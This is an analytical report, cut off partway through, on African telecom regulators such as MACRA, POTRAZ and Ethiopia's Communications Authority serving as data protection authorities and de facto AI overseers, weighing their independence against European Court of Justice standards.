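# Telecom regulators as overseers of personal data and AI: independence, competence and enforcement

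## How telecom regulators came to oversee personal data and AI

A telecom regulator is a public agency that licenses the companies running phone and internet networks and sets the terms on which they operate. In several countries, most of them in Africa, it also enforces data protection law, which covers hospitals, banks, employers and ministries as well as phone companies. Most of these countries have no law on artificial intelligence, so data protection law is often the only statute under which a person can contest a decision that software has made about them. In those cases the telecom regulator, which began by allocating radio spectrum, is the closest thing the country has to an AI regulator.

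Most of the laws behind this arrangement date from 2021 or later, and lawyers and officials disagree about whether it is wise. Officials who defend it argue that a new body would duplicate an existing one. Critics answer that a telecom regulator depends too much on the government and on the companies it licenses to police how either uses people's data.

### Two mandates in one agency

Many telecom regulators are converged regulators, meaning they also regulate other communications fields such as broadcasting, post or internet services. Examples are Zimbabwe's Postal and Telecommunications Regulatory Authority (POTRAZ) and the Malawi Communications Regulatory Authority (MACRA). Their work is mostly economic and technical. They issue licences, assign radio frequencies so that signals do not interfere, monitor prices and service quality, and settle disputes between operators. They deal with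 a small number of large firms year after year, and much of their income comes from those firms.

A data protection authority (DPA) is the public body that enforces a country's law on the use of personal data. It oversees all data controllers, meaning any person or body that decides why and how to use personal data, so its remit includes village clinics and tax offices as well as mobile networks. Under Malawi's *Data Protection Act* (2024), the authority writes guidelines, keeps a register of large data controllers, publishes information about data breaches, judges whether foreign countries protect data well enough to receive it, and investigates complaints. Because the state is itself a heavy user of personal data, a DPA sometimes has to stand up to the government as well as to companies, as Abdulrauf points out in *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa*.

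Most African data protection laws create a new data protection authority (DPA), as Kenya's did in 2019 when it set up the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. This makes the DPA a separate body, though not necessarily an independent one. A law can instead give the role to an existing agency. Section 4 of Malawi's Data Protection Act designates MACRA, the communications regulator, as the DPA. The *Review of the Malawi Data Protection Act 2024*, published by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes this choice as a departure from African convention and closer to the arrangement in Zambia, where the commissioner's office sits under the communications ministry. CIPIT guesses that Malawi chose this model to reduce administrative costs.

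Ethiopia took a less direct route. A 2020 draft of its data protection law provided for a new Data Protection Commission. The version that parliament adopted on 4 April 2024 gives the role to the Ethiopian Communications Authority instead. The law has been in force since 24 July 2024, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. In January 2024, the authority's director general had told a newspaper that a new institution would be redundant because the authority already held a similar mandate. Yilma (2025), in *Follies of Ethiopia’s Data Protection Legislation*, rejects this claim, arguing that the authority's mandate covered telecoms and that the closest its founding law came to data protection was a clause requiring it to "promote information security, data privacy and protection". On that reading, the 2024 law gave a telecom regulator new power over every office in the country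 that keeps files on people.

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the telecom regulator gained its data protection role through a ministerial order rather than a law. The Digital Code of March 2023 provides for a new data protection authority, which the prime minister has to set up by decree, but no decree appeared. On 17 August 2024 the minister for posts and telecoms provisionally gave that authority's tasks, and those of two other bodies planned in the Code, to the telecom regulator, ARPTC (ARPTIC in the order). Kandolo (2024), in *Régulation du numérique en RDC*, called this unexpected, since the Code had raised hopes of specialised regulators. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that many of the country's lawyers consider the order illegal, though nobody had challenged it. In September 2025 the regulator issued a decision on how data controllers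 must declare their processing, and Kandolo (2026) calls that decision illegal in the title of *Illégalité de la décision de l’ARPTC*.

These choices respond to a shared problem. African parliaments have passed data protection laws faster than governments have built the bodies to enforce them. Abdulrauf counts 36 African countries with a legal framework for data protection and only about 16 with some institution to enforce it. allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) describes many countries that still have no oversight body, or have one without the resources to do its work. Designating an existing telecom regulator solves this problem, at least on paper, because the agency already has a building, a payroll and a director.

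### The countries with a telecom-housed authority

At least six African countries have what can be called a telecom-housed authority, meaning a DPA that is, or sits inside, the telecom regulator.

| Country | Authority | Legal basis | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | Telecommunications/ICT regulatory authority (ARTCI) | Law No. 2013-450 on personal data | June 2013 | Host of the 2026 conference of African DPAs |
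| Zimbabwe | POTRAZ | Cyber and Data Protection Act, No. 5 of 2021 | In force March 2022 | Licensing rules for data controllers added in 2024 |
| Eswatini | Eswatini Communications Commission | Data Protection Act, 2022 | Gazette of 4 March 2022 | Data controllers must notify the Commission of their processing |
| Malawi | MACRA | Data Protection Act, No. 3 of 2024 | Gazette of 2 February 2024 | Move to an independent institution under way |
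| Ethiopia | Ethiopian Communications Authority | Personal Data Protection Proclamation No. 1321/2024 | In force 24 July 2024 | Permanent designation |
| DR Congo | ARPTC (ARPTIC) | Ministerial order under the Digital Code of 2023 | 17 August 2024 | Provisional, of disputed legality |

Côte d'Ivoire's case is the oldest and most settled. The Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of DPAs, lists ARTCI beside the separate commissions of Benin and Burkina Faso in its *WG AID Annual Report 2025*, and GSMA's *NADPA 2026* describes ARTCI hosting the continent's DPAs in Abidjan. Malawi's arrangement may not last. According to *Malawi Secures World Bank Backing to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Data Protection Frameworks* (Onyeagoro, 2026), MACRA said in March 2026 that it was working to make the DPA, which operates under it for now, an independent institution. The plan came only two years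 after the Act, which would need amending because it names MACRA as the authority in two places.

The law firm Hogan Lovells groups Eswatini with Côte d'Ivoire, Chad, Zimbabwe, Rwanda and, until 2022, Nigeria, as countries that gave data protection to a regulator they already had. That is accurate, but Rwanda, Chad and Nigeria did not choose a telecom regulator. Rwanda's 2021 law gives enforcement to the National Cyber Security Authority, and the utilities regulator, which covers telecoms, may only help write rules for its own sector. Chad also chose a cybersecurity body, the agency for computer security and electronic certification (ANSICE). Nigeria used its IT development agency, NITDA, while a different body, the Nigerian Communications Commission, licensed the phone companies. In 2022 the president approved a separate Data Protection Bureau, partly because lawyers disputed whether NITDA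 could issue binding data protection rules. The distinction matters because a cybersecurity agency does not depend on fees from mobile operators, though it may be uncomfortably close to the security services.

The arrangement also exists outside Africa. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act designates the Info-communications Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, as the country's Personal Data Protection Commission.

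### From personal data to AI

MACRA's authority over AI comes from the definitions in Malawi's Data Protection Act, which does not mention artificial intelligence. "Processing" covers any operation on personal data, automated or not, so it includes both training a model on personal data and giving it personal data in use. According to Mondaq's *AI, personal data protection and corporate liability in Ethiopia*, developers frequently train AI systems on personal data. A system that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers cannot work without it. The Act also defines "profiling" as automated processing that evaluates or predicts a person's performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability, behaviour or movements. Most of the AI that a bank or a ministry would want to use on the public falls under that definition.

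The second link is a right over automated decisions, which software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. Section 25 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a written law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has consented. In each of those cases, the data controller must still take appropriate measures to safeguard the person's rights and interests.

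If a lender in Blantyre uses a model to accept or refuse loan applications, with no employee reviewing the result, section 30 requires it to write a data protection impact assessment before it starts and send it to MACRA. The assessment sets out what the system does and how it could affect people's rights. Section 30 requires one wherever a data controller will process personal data with "an automated processing system", which on a literal reading includes payroll software. When the lender collects an applicant's details, section 15 requires it to disclose that it makes automated decisions. A refusal of credit is very likely a decision with a significant effect, so section 25 applies. The lender will probably answer that the applicant consented, or that the contract required a quick automated answer. The dispute would then be about what counts as appropriate measures, which the Act does not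 define, so MACRA has to judge. The Act's European model, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is more precise and lets a person demand that a human step in, put their own case and contest the decision.

A refused applicant has ninety days to complain, and MACRA must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous or vexatious. It can also open an investigation without a complaint if it has reasonable grounds. Its investigators can question people, demand documents and sworn statements, and require whoever holds a device to hand over the information on it in a readable form. That last power is the one most likely to reach an AI system's logs and inputs. If MACRA then concludes that the lender has broken the Act, or is likely to, section 45 obliges it to issue a compliance order. Such an order can require the lender to:

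- comply with a specified provision, such as section 25;
- stop the practice, in this case the automated refusals;
- compensate the applicant;
- account for the profits it made from the breach;
- pay an administrative penalty of up to 20 million kwacha;
- do anything else that MACRA considers "just and appropriate".

The final item seems broad enough to let MACRA order that a member of staff review every refusal. A company that ignores an order to change its conduct commits an offence and faces a fine of 50 million kwacha, while an individual faces a fine of 10 million kwacha and two years in prison. Unpaid compensation and penalties become a civil debt. The lender has thirty days to ask the High Court to review MACRA's decision, and the applicant can still sue the lender directly.

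These powers are useful in a country without an AI law, but they cover only part of what people mean by AI oversight. Because section 25 is limited by the word "solely", a bank that has a clerk confirm each score may argue that the section no longer applies, and MACRA would have to decide whether the clerk had actually reviewed the scores. Section 26 allows restrictions on all of these rights for national security, crime, public health, social security and the state's economic interests, which cover many of the uses citizens might fear most. Harms that do not involve personal data fall outside the Act, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to an anonymous user or a model helps someone write malicious code.

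Other countries also regulate AI through data protection law. In Zimbabwe, according to African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute*, someone whom an algorithm rejects for credit or a job, or flags for fraud, has recourse under the Cyber and Data Protection Act, with POTRAZ as the authority. The paper adds that many organisations using AI there do not know that they fall under the Act's provisions on automated processing. Data protection law can play this role even where the data protection authority is separate from the telecom regulator, as it is in Kenya. EY (2026) describes general legislation, above all the Data Protection Act, as the main source of AI rules there so far. In Ethiopia, the national AI policy of 2024 makes the Ethiopian AI Institute the coordinating body, while the binding law that bears on AI includes the data protection proclamation, according to the Oxford Institute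 of Technology and Justice's *Ethiopia’s emerging AI in criminal justice* (2026). The communications regulator holds the legal power over personal data.

### AI duties given outright

A government can also give AI oversight to the telecom regulator directly, without first putting it in charge of data protection. The clearest examples are in Europe, where the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems and can order changes or fines. Lithuania chose its Communications Regulatory Authority. Finland made Traficom, its transport and communications agency, the central contact point, and Ireland included its communications regulator, ComReg, in a longer list of sector regulators. Germany's AI law gives the lead to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy, post and railways, with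 a unit inside it whose decisions neither the rest of the agency nor the ministry may direct.

All four countries already had a working data protection authority when they made these choices, and they kept it. A Lithuanian who objects to an automated decision can still go to the data protection inspectorate. In Malawi and Zimbabwe, the telecom regulator is the only data protection authority, so adding AI duties to it would give one agency responsibilities that the European states have divided.

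In Africa, governments have mostly proposed such duties without legislating for them. Zimbabwe's AI strategy of March 2026 houses a steering committee in POTRAZ, according to MISA Zimbabwe's *Legislative and Regulatory Reform in Zimbabwe’s Digital Sector* (2026), but the strategy has no force of law. Regulators in two other countries are preparing sandboxes, where companies test new products under supervision. The plan by Malawi's regulator, MACRA, covers AI, connected devices and big data (Onyeagoro, 2025, *MACRA Prepares Regulatory Sandbox to Drive Malawi’s Digital Innovation*). Namibia's communications regulator is drafting one for AI, satellite broadband and blockchain (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia’s Communications Regulator Drafts Sandbox to Test AI*). A sandbox lets the regulator see new systems before they reach the market, but does not by itself give it power over systems outside the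 sandbox.

Malawi may go further. Its government is drafting an AI Bill, which the ICT minister wanted in parliament before December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Malawi drafts AI Bill*. The outline in ITWeb Africa's *Malawi drafts AI bill to govern public sector tech* includes a regulatory framework but doesn't name a regulator. MACRA also plans to use AI itself. ITWeb Africa's *Malawi advances cybersecurity, smart city plans* describes its proposal for a pilot in Blantyre with intelligent surveillance cameras. Section 30 of the Data Protection Act requires anyone who systematically monitors a public area on a large scale to first file an impact assessment with the authority, so MACRA will be filing with itself if it runs the cameras.

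Elsewhere the trend is away from telecom regulators. Kenya's 2026 bill would create an independent AI Commissioner. According to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), South Africa's draft AI policy favoured spreading the work across existing sector regulators. The government withdrew the draft in April 2026 after reports that it cited some academic articles that did not exist.

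### Independence and capture

Most of the disagreement about placing data protection authorities inside telecom regulators is about independence. The early international texts on data protection, the OECD guidelines of 1980 and the Council of Europe convention of 1981, did not call for an enforcement body. A UN resolution of 1990 was the first to call for an independent one. The EU's 1995 directive then required "complete independence", a phrase that the EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted strictly and that the GDPR kept. None of this settled what a legislature has to write into a statute to make an authority independent. The most useful answer comes from Graham Greenleaf, an Australian privacy scholar. Abdulrauf reports that Greenleaf reviewed the international sources that predate the GDPR and found five attributes of independence that are most common and seven that are less common.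 The table compares them with Malawi's Data Protection Act.

| Greenleaf's attribute | Malawi's Data Protection Act |
|---|---|
| **Most common** | |
| Establishment by legislation rather than executive order | Yes, section 4 |
| Power to investigate and report without direction or permission from government | Yes, sections 4 and 44 |
| Fixed term of office | No provision |
| Removal only for defined reasons, with procedural safeguards | No provision |
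| Powers and duties to report directly to parliament or the public | Partly: a duty to publish information, none to report to parliament |
| **Less common** | |
| Immunity from personal lawsuits over official duties | No provision |
| Appointment by the legislature rather than the executive | No provision |
| Resources set independently of the executive | No provision; the minister makes the regulations on fees |
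| Required qualifications for members | No provision |
| Ban on holding other positions at the same time | No provision |
| Ban on appointing people whose background creates a conflict of interest | No provision |
| Right of appeal to a court against the authority's decisions | Yes, section 46 |

MACRA's leaders may still have protection where the rows are empty, but it would come from the Communications Act, which Malawi's parliament wrote for a body that licenses broadcasters and phone companies. In general, a telecom regulator designated as a DPA inherits its terms of office, dismissal rules and budget from telecom law, whose drafters were not thinking about an agency that might have to order a ministry to stop using a database. DR Congo's arrangement fails at the first row because a ministerial order created it and another could end it.

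The table covers only formal independence, the protection from outside control that the law gives a regulator. Actual independence is how far the regulator decides free of outside control in practice. A director with a protected term may still avoid trouble with the president's office, and one with no protection may resist pressure. Abdulrauf regards detailed legal provisions as a necessary first step but notes that they do not automatically produce independence. Formal provisions can also contradict each other. Ethiopia's 2019 communications law establishes its regulator as an "independent" authority, yet the prime minister appoints both the director general and the board. When the director general defended the regulator's independence, he described it as accountable to the prime minister, an answer Yilma considers self-refuting.

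Abdulrauf quotes Kuner and other privacy scholars as saying that no public authority can or should be wholly independent, because somebody has to be able to check it. That is why Greenleaf's list includes a right of appeal. An appeal lets a court overturn a decision after the regulator has made it, whereas a minister who can forbid an investigation can prevent the regulator from reaching a decision at all.

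Independence is meant to prevent capture, in which a regulator's decisions bend towards the interests of someone it ought to be regulating. In industry capture, the decisions favour the firms. This can happen without bribes, because regulators and companies share engineers, information and a view of what is reasonable, and the companies attend every consultation while their customers do not. In political capture, the government of the day influences decisions through appointments, budgets or a telephone call. The African Union's 2018 data protection guidelines cover both kinds when they warn that a DPA is unlikely to succeed under "undue political, administrative or commercial pressure". The Union's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data, known as the Malabo Convention, tries to prevent both by barring members of the government, and business executives with shares in technology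 companies, from sitting on a DPA.

Such rules work on individuals but do much less for an authority housed in a telecom regulator, where the conflict comes from the agency's other job. MACRA licenses mobile operators and collects fees from them, so it has an interest in their finances even if no board member owns shares in one. Where the government owns all or part of an operator, a single case can expose the authority to both kinds of capture, because an investigation into the company's use of customer data is also an investigation into the state's property.

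## The case for using the existing telecom regulator

Officials who place data protection inside a telecom regulator mostly argue that this is quicker and cheaper than setting up a second agency, and that the regulator already has its own inspectors and income. Ethiopian officials had to defend this position in public against people who wanted a separate commission, so their debate best shows the arguments on both sides.

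### The Ethiopian debate

Ethiopia's Ministry of Innovation and Technology initially agreed with the critics. Dadhi (2021) reported in the newspaper *Addis Fortune* that the drafters of the ministry's 2020 bill wanted the proposed Data Protection Commission to answer to parliament. Abiyot Bayou, who directed the ministry's digital transformation programme, said the commission needed to be impartial because it would have to monitor government organisations. Even under this plan, the prime minister would have appointed the commissioners, subject to parliament's approval, and parliament could have folded the commission into a ministry.

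By late 2023 the ministry had dropped the commission. *Bill looks to grant Comms Authority control over data privacy* (Yoseph, 2023) reports that the ministry kept policy and strategy and gave the rest to the Ethiopian Communications Authority. The authority would register data controllers, inspect them at any time, rule on complaints within three weeks, impose fines and decide which "critical data" had to stay on servers inside the country. Anyone unhappy with a ruling could appeal to the Federal High Court. The ministry had cut at least twenty articles from the earlier bill. Not all the cuts favoured the government, since they included clauses that exempted the prime minister's office from some of the rules on security grounds.

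At a parliamentary committee hearing on 10 January 2024, Balcha Reba, the authority's director general, defended its designation. He argued that a new body would be redundant because the authority already had "a similar mandate" and was "free and independent" (Endale, 2024). Gebre (2024) reports in *Addis Fortune* that he also cited the authority's experience of overseeing telecom operators. The ministry's legal head, Ayalneh Lemma, compared the authority's position with that of the national statistics service and the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman comparison is awkward because that office reports to parliament, as the critics wanted the commission to do.

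Befekadu Hailu, who ran the Center for Advancement of Rights and Democracy (CARD), an Ethiopian rights group, replied that a government institution could not be "impartial or free from the influence of the government's executive branch". Getachew Girma of the Biotechnology and Emerging Technologies Institute asked how the authority could regulate biometric data. Even the legal director of the state's information security agency was uneasy, because the draft let the regulator's officials process personal data. The innovation minister left many of these questions unanswered. Parliament adopted the law that April without changing the designation, and Yilma records one vote against it.

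CARD bases its objection on the authority's place in government, and Yilma adds that a prime minister who appoints the authority's leaders can also remove them. The problem predates the data protection bill, since the *Draft Communication Service Proclamation* (2019) already made the authority both independent and accountable to the prime minister. When parliament passed that law, DLA Piper's *Ethiopian Communications Service Proclamation* (2019) questioned whether the authority could withstand political pressure under this arrangement. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026), the government's amended constitution merges the offices of head of government and head of state in a single President, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed will take up the new post under transitional provisions. The authority will presumably answer to that President.

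The authority's own 2021 directive on the rights of telecom customers left data protection to a future law, which supports Yilma's reply that the authority was not already doing the work. Balcha's claim of redundancy has some force within telecoms. In a newspaper commentary four years before the data protection law passed, Yilma (2020) complained that the authority's draft directive for telecom customers set its own standards on personal data, and that its rules on reporting breaches clashed with the data protection bill. Two agencies would have had to negotiate over that clash, whereas one can settle it alone, but this benefit is limited to one sector. Yilma also pointed out that the 2019 communications law had given the authority powers that duplicated those of the information security agency, such as vetting equipment before it joins the network, so overlap does not seem to have troubled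 the government then.

Yilma suspects that careless redrafting by parliament's committee or the justice ministry removed the commission. Yoseph reports that innovation ministry officials abandoned the plan before the hearing, which makes this less likely and suggests a deliberate choice. But neither Balcha nor Ayalneh, as reported, addressed the ministry's own earlier argument that a body monitoring the government should answer to parliament.

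Ethiopia has since begun to reconsider a similar merger. A restructuring moved the tribunals of its former Trade Competition and Consumer Protection Authority into the ordinary courts and the authority's remaining regulatory work into the trade ministry. According to Capital Newspaper's *Ethiopia moves to re-establish trade competition and consumer protection authority* (2026), the ministry is now consulting on draft legislation to bring the authority back as an autonomous institution. Endalew Mekonnen, the state minister responsible, said changes in the market had shown the need for a dedicated body. The parallel is imperfect, because a ministry is a worse place to put a regulator's work than another regulator is, and because the reform also combines scattered duties, which Balcha would support. Still, the government is proposing to pay for a separate agency after trying to do without one.

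### Speed and cost

In Zimbabwe, an official of POTRAZ told researchers for MISA Zimbabwe's *Continuing and Emerging Issues for Data Protection Authorities* that a separate authority would have been costly and would have delayed enforcement. The official added that the arrangement might later lead to a separate and independent body. This is a more modest position than Balcha's, since the official defended designation as a first step and conceded that a separate authority might eventually be better.

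Lesotho is the best evidence for using the existing telecom regulator. Its parliament passed a data protection act in 2011, but the government has still not appointed the commission that the act provides for, according to *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026) by Cenfri, a South African think tank that works on financial regulation. People in Lesotho whose banks misuse their data therefore have no authority to complain to. If the act had named an existing regulator, they would at least have had one.

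However, designating an existing regulator does not by itself create an inspectorate, and the countries that chose designation have also been slow to build one. A month after Ethiopia's law took effect, Balcha told Shemsu (2024), in *Ethiopia's Delicate Dance with Personal Data Protection*, that the first phase would be to create an administrative structure able to handle the new responsibilities. In November 2025, almost sixteen months after the law took effect, the authority previewed a portal where data controllers can register, at a workshop hosted with Huawei. Addis Fortune's *ECA Launches Digital Portal to Enforce Data Protection* describes the portal as the first practical step towards enforcement. In Zimbabwe, POTRAZ set 1 September 2026 as the start of mandatory inspections, about four and a half years after the Act came into force, according to Telecompaper's *Potraz begins mandatory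 data protection inspections across Zimbabwe*.

This evidence shows that designating the existing regulator mostly saves the wait for a legal enforcer. The regulator still has to hire people, write directives and build a register, as a new commission would. The evidence doesn't prove that a new body would have been quicker, and Lesotho's was plainly slower.

The cost saving has a similar limit. A telecom regulator that takes on data protection can use the same director, payroll office and buildings for both jobs, but it has never employed people to investigate a hospital's patient records. It must either spend much of the saving on hiring them or save money by leaving part of the work undone.

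### Staff and inspectors

The telecom regulator already has staff who are used to entering premises and demanding documents. Ethiopia's 2019 communications law even lets the authority's inspectors search and seize without a warrant, a power that Yilma criticised in 2020 as a threat to privacy. A new commission would have needed time to recruit and train its own inspectors.

MISA Zimbabwe gives the best theoretical support for using the existing telecom regulator, although it has concerns about designating one and regards independence as essential. It argues that independence can become "irrelevant or insufficient" when an authority lacks the technical and administrative means to handle problems such as data breaches, smart-city surveillance or transfers of data abroad. Without investigators, an authority would not have stopped any of these, even if its commissioner were protected. A legislature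 with little money might therefore reasonably accept a less independent body that can act.

That bargain depends on whether experience regulating phone companies carries over to personal data, and the early signs in Ethiopia were not encouraging. In a 2020 commentary, Yilma read the authority's draft customer directive as letting operators keep personal data for as long as a customer stays with them, and possibly without limit where that suits the operator's commercial interests. This is one critic's reading of a draft, but the draft came from the agency whose record with telecom operators Balcha later offered as its qualification.

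The regulator also handles personal data itself. The 2019 law provides for a national register of SIM card holders and lets the regulator decide what personal information it contains. A subscriber who thinks the register contains too much would have to complain to the body that chose its contents. This is similar to the concern the security agency's lawyer raised at the hearing.

### Income outside the treasury

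The argument from income bears most directly on independence. Addis Insight's *Ethiopian Communications Authority Introduces New License Fees* (2024) reports that licensed companies pay the Ethiopian Communications Authority 1% of their gross income each year, while data centres pay 0.5% of revenue plus a licence fee of 500,000 birr. The authority sets these charges itself, through its *Communications Service License and Regulatory Fees Directive No. 1024/2024* (2024). Gebre reported that only a quarter of its budget came from the treasury at the time of the 2024 hearing.

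A separate authority often has no comparable source of income. MISA Zimbabwe notes that South Africa's Information Regulator, which observers consider the closest thing to an independent DPA in southern Africa, is funded through the justice ministry. That ministry is a data controller the regulator is supposed to supervise. A government can punish such a body simply by freezing its budget. It would have to change the law or the fee rules to do the same to a regulator that collects a share of the industry's turnover.

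At the time, Ermias Mamo, a lawyer who follows Ethiopia's digital sector, suspected that budget rather than need drove the choice of the authority, and Gebre found people in the industry wondering the same thing. The draft law let the authority set fees connected with data privacy, so the new role could also bring in income. That slightly weakens the funding argument for using the existing regulator, because parliament could have given a separate commission the same power and freed it from the treasury in the same way. Money from operators also does not protect the director general from dismissal by the prime minister.

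### Whether the arguments point to telecoms at all

Most of these arguments would favour any existing agency. Substituting a financial regulator or a ministry for the telecom regulator in each argument shows how much of the case is specific to telecoms.

| Argument | Financial regulator, such as a central bank | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Holds | Holds |
| Lower cost | Holds | Holds |
| Avoiding a redundant agency | Holds, since banks already follow rules on customer data | Weak, unless the ministry already regulates how others use data |
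| Existing staff and inspectors | Holds, since it already examines banks | Depends on the ministry |
| Income outside the treasury | Holds | Fails |

A ministry compares poorly with a regulator on income, and it lacks the separate legal personality that lets a regulator at least claim to be independent. Those are good reasons to prefer a regulator to a ministry, but not to prefer the telecom regulator to the central bank, which in Ethiopia had the better claim to a "similar mandate". Shemsu writes that the country's progress in overseeing digital services had come largely in finance and singles out the National Bank of Ethiopia's directives on payment companies and consumer protection.

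One argument for using the telecom regulator could be that it knows the operators best, and they hold records on a large part of the population. More than 70 million Ethiopians own a phone, by Shemsu's figure. But the largest operator, Ethio telecom, belongs to the state, which weakens this argument. The regulator was more likely chosen for departmental reasons. The innovation ministry wrote the data protection bill, and it had regulated telecoms itself until the 2019 law created the authority.

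### Cenfri's case for sector regulators

Cenfri argues more fully for using existing regulators, mainly financial ones. It argues that African states copied the "omnibus" approach of the EU's GDPR, in which one law covers every sector and a dedicated DPA enforces it. Everyone then has the same obligations, but these are often vague, and many states cannot staff the institution needed to enforce them. South Africa's Information Regulator is among the best resourced on the continent, yet it still reports severe capacity constraints and difficulty keeping skilled people. Sector regulators were often protecting customers' data before there was a general law.

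Cenfri therefore wants sector regulators to do more. A sector regulator could write and enforce detailed rules for its own industry under the DPA's oversight, have more freedom to interpret the national law, or just help the DPA draft guidance. Cenfri cites two precedents. South Africa's Information Regulator has issued codes of conduct for banks and credit bureaus, though Cenfri acknowledges that industry associations drafted them, rather than a sector regulator. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office sign agreements that set out who does what, and they work together on AI sandboxes.

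Both precedents involve a separate DPA, which Cenfri does not propose to remove. Cenfri reads the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area as obliging states to adopt or keep the omnibus approach. A telecom regulator can enforce one law across all sectors, but whether it counts as a dedicated DPA is at least doubtful.

The proposal therefore only partly supports designation. It backs the claim that existing regulators have knowledge and resources that a new DPA would lack, and that governments waste these by starting from nothing. But the knowledge Cenfri values is specific to each regulator's own sector. A telecom regulator would know no more about hospital records than a new commission would, and it would have less reason to learn, since hospitals are not its main business. Cenfri's scheme also relies on the DPA to oversee the rules that sector regulators write.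 In Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, the same body would both draft and review the data rules for phone companies.

Cenfri's scheme needs a DPA to do the overseeing, so it cannot start in countries without one, such as Lesotho. The POTRAZ official's version of the argument, in which an existing regulator holds the role until a separate authority can take it over, is strongest in those countries.

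## The case for a separate independent authority

Ministries, tax offices and police forces hold records on almost everyone in a country, so a DPA that does its job will eventually have to investigate the government. This is the main reason to make it a separate authority. Officials are unlikely to investigate a ministry that can end their careers or cut their budget, and a citizen with a complaint against that ministry has little reason to trust them. The Ethiopian critics of designation made this argument, and it applies wherever a minister has power over the regulator.

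Regulators themselves report the same difficulty. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson's *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face* draws on a 2021 roundtable of African and Latin American DPAs and on eight interviews. It identifies a shortage of resources and threats to independence as the two main obstacles to effective oversight, and finds that threats to independence do most harm to enforcement against public bodies. The two obstacles often occur together, particularly when the executive or a parent organisation controls the DPA's budget. A telecom regulator can be that parent organisation, and if it decides how much of its income goes to data protection, it can underfund the work without any minister intervening.

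### What the African and European texts require

Abdulrauf quotes the 1990 UN resolution as specifying "independence vis-à-vis persons or agencies responsible for processing" data. Taken literally, this includes independence from the government whenever the government itself processes data. Later African texts include the African Union's Malabo Convention, a Supplementary Act of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and a model law of the Southern African Development Community (SADC). They all call for an independent administrative authority but differ in how much they add. The table compares them with Article 52 of the GDPR.

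| Text | Legal force | What it adds to the word "independent" |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention, Article 11 | Binds states that ratify it | No members from the government, and no business executives with shares in technology companies |
| ECOWAS Supplementary Act, Articles 14 to 17 | Binds ECOWAS members | Similar bans; members qualified in law, information technology or another relevant field; immunity for opinions expressed in office |
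| SADC Model Law, section 3 | Template for national laws | No instructions from other public authorities; members competent in data protection, privacy or communications technology; rules on terms of office and removal; immunity |
| GDPR, Article 52 | Binds EU members | No direct or indirect influence and no instructions from anybody; no incompatible occupation; enough people, money and premises; its own staff, under its exclusive direction; a separate, public annual budget |

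Abdulrauf's main criticism of the African texts is that they fall short on how members are appointed and whether the authority has adequate resources. These gaps are serious because a president could pick every member of a DPA, and a finance minister could halve its budget, without breaking the rules on outside shareholdings. The African Union's 2018 guidelines list a lack of resources among the threats to independence, but they are only guidance. Abdulrauf also finds that the regional texts have so far had little effect on national law.

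None of the African texts rules out designating a telecom regulator, which can comply with their bans by keeping ministers and technology shareholders off its board. The ECOWAS and SADC texts accept a background in communications technology as a qualification. A 2019 declaration of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is harder to satisfy, since it calls for independent privacy bodies to include experts in human rights and privacy, whom a telecom regulator has had no reason to appoint. Most designations are weakest on the basic requirement of independence. Zimbabwe's 2021 Act, for example, contains no provision on the independence of POTRAZ. Abdulrauf finds this strange, because the same Act requires data protection officers inside companies to work independently.

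### What the European Court of Justice has ruled

European judges have given the most detailed account of what independence requires, because three governments in turn argued that they had already provided it. The cases all depended on the meaning of "complete independence" in the EU's 1995 directive.

The first was the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2010). In Germany, commissioners who answered only to parliament oversaw public bodies, while separate authorities oversaw private companies. The governments of the Länder, Germany's federal states, could scrutinise those authorities' decisions, and the European Commission objected. Germany replied that "complete independence" meant independence from the companies, and that the scrutiny was an internal check to keep the authorities within the law.

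The Court accepted that this was the aim but still ruled against Germany. It reasoned that a government can have its own interest in how a private company uses data. The government may be the company's partner or customer, may want the company's databases for taxation or policing, or may want to protect a firm that matters to the regional economy. The ruling concerned private companies in general, but it is relevant to telecoms because a mobile operator can give a government all three interests at once.

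The Court found the "mere risk" of political influence sufficient, without looking for proof that any government had interfered. This was partly because of what it called "prior compliance", in which an authority that knows what its overseers will accept may adjust its decisions in advance. Such influence leaves no trace, since nobody issues an instruction or overturns a decision. The Court added that people must be able to see a DPA as above any suspicion of partiality. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2010), which oversees the EU's own institutions and had supported the Commission in the case, summarised the ruling as meaning that a DPA "must also not be part of government".

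Germany's best argument was that a DPA can demand a company's files and forbid it to process data, and that under the German constitution a minister who answers to parliament should be responsible for such powers. The Court replied that a body outside the ministerial hierarchy can still be accountable, because parliament or the government may appoint its head, the legislature defines its powers and can demand reports, and the courts review its decisions. The European standard therefore allows a government to choose who runs the DPA but not to supervise that person's decisions.

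The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Austria* (2012) is the closest European parallel to a data protection authority (DPA) housed in a telecom regulator, because the Austrian DPA worked inside another organisation. Its six part-time members had five-year terms, and by law they were to be independent and "not be bound by instructions of any kind". According to Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities*, Austria read the German ruling narrowly and argued that the directive required only this freedom from instructions.

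The Court called freedom from instructions essential but insufficient, and found three faults in how the DPA worked day to day:

- **The managing member.** One member ran the daily business and had to be a federal official. In practice this was always someone from the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. No superior could tell the official how to decide a case, but one could appraise the official's work and affect their promotion, which the Court thought could lead to "prior compliance".
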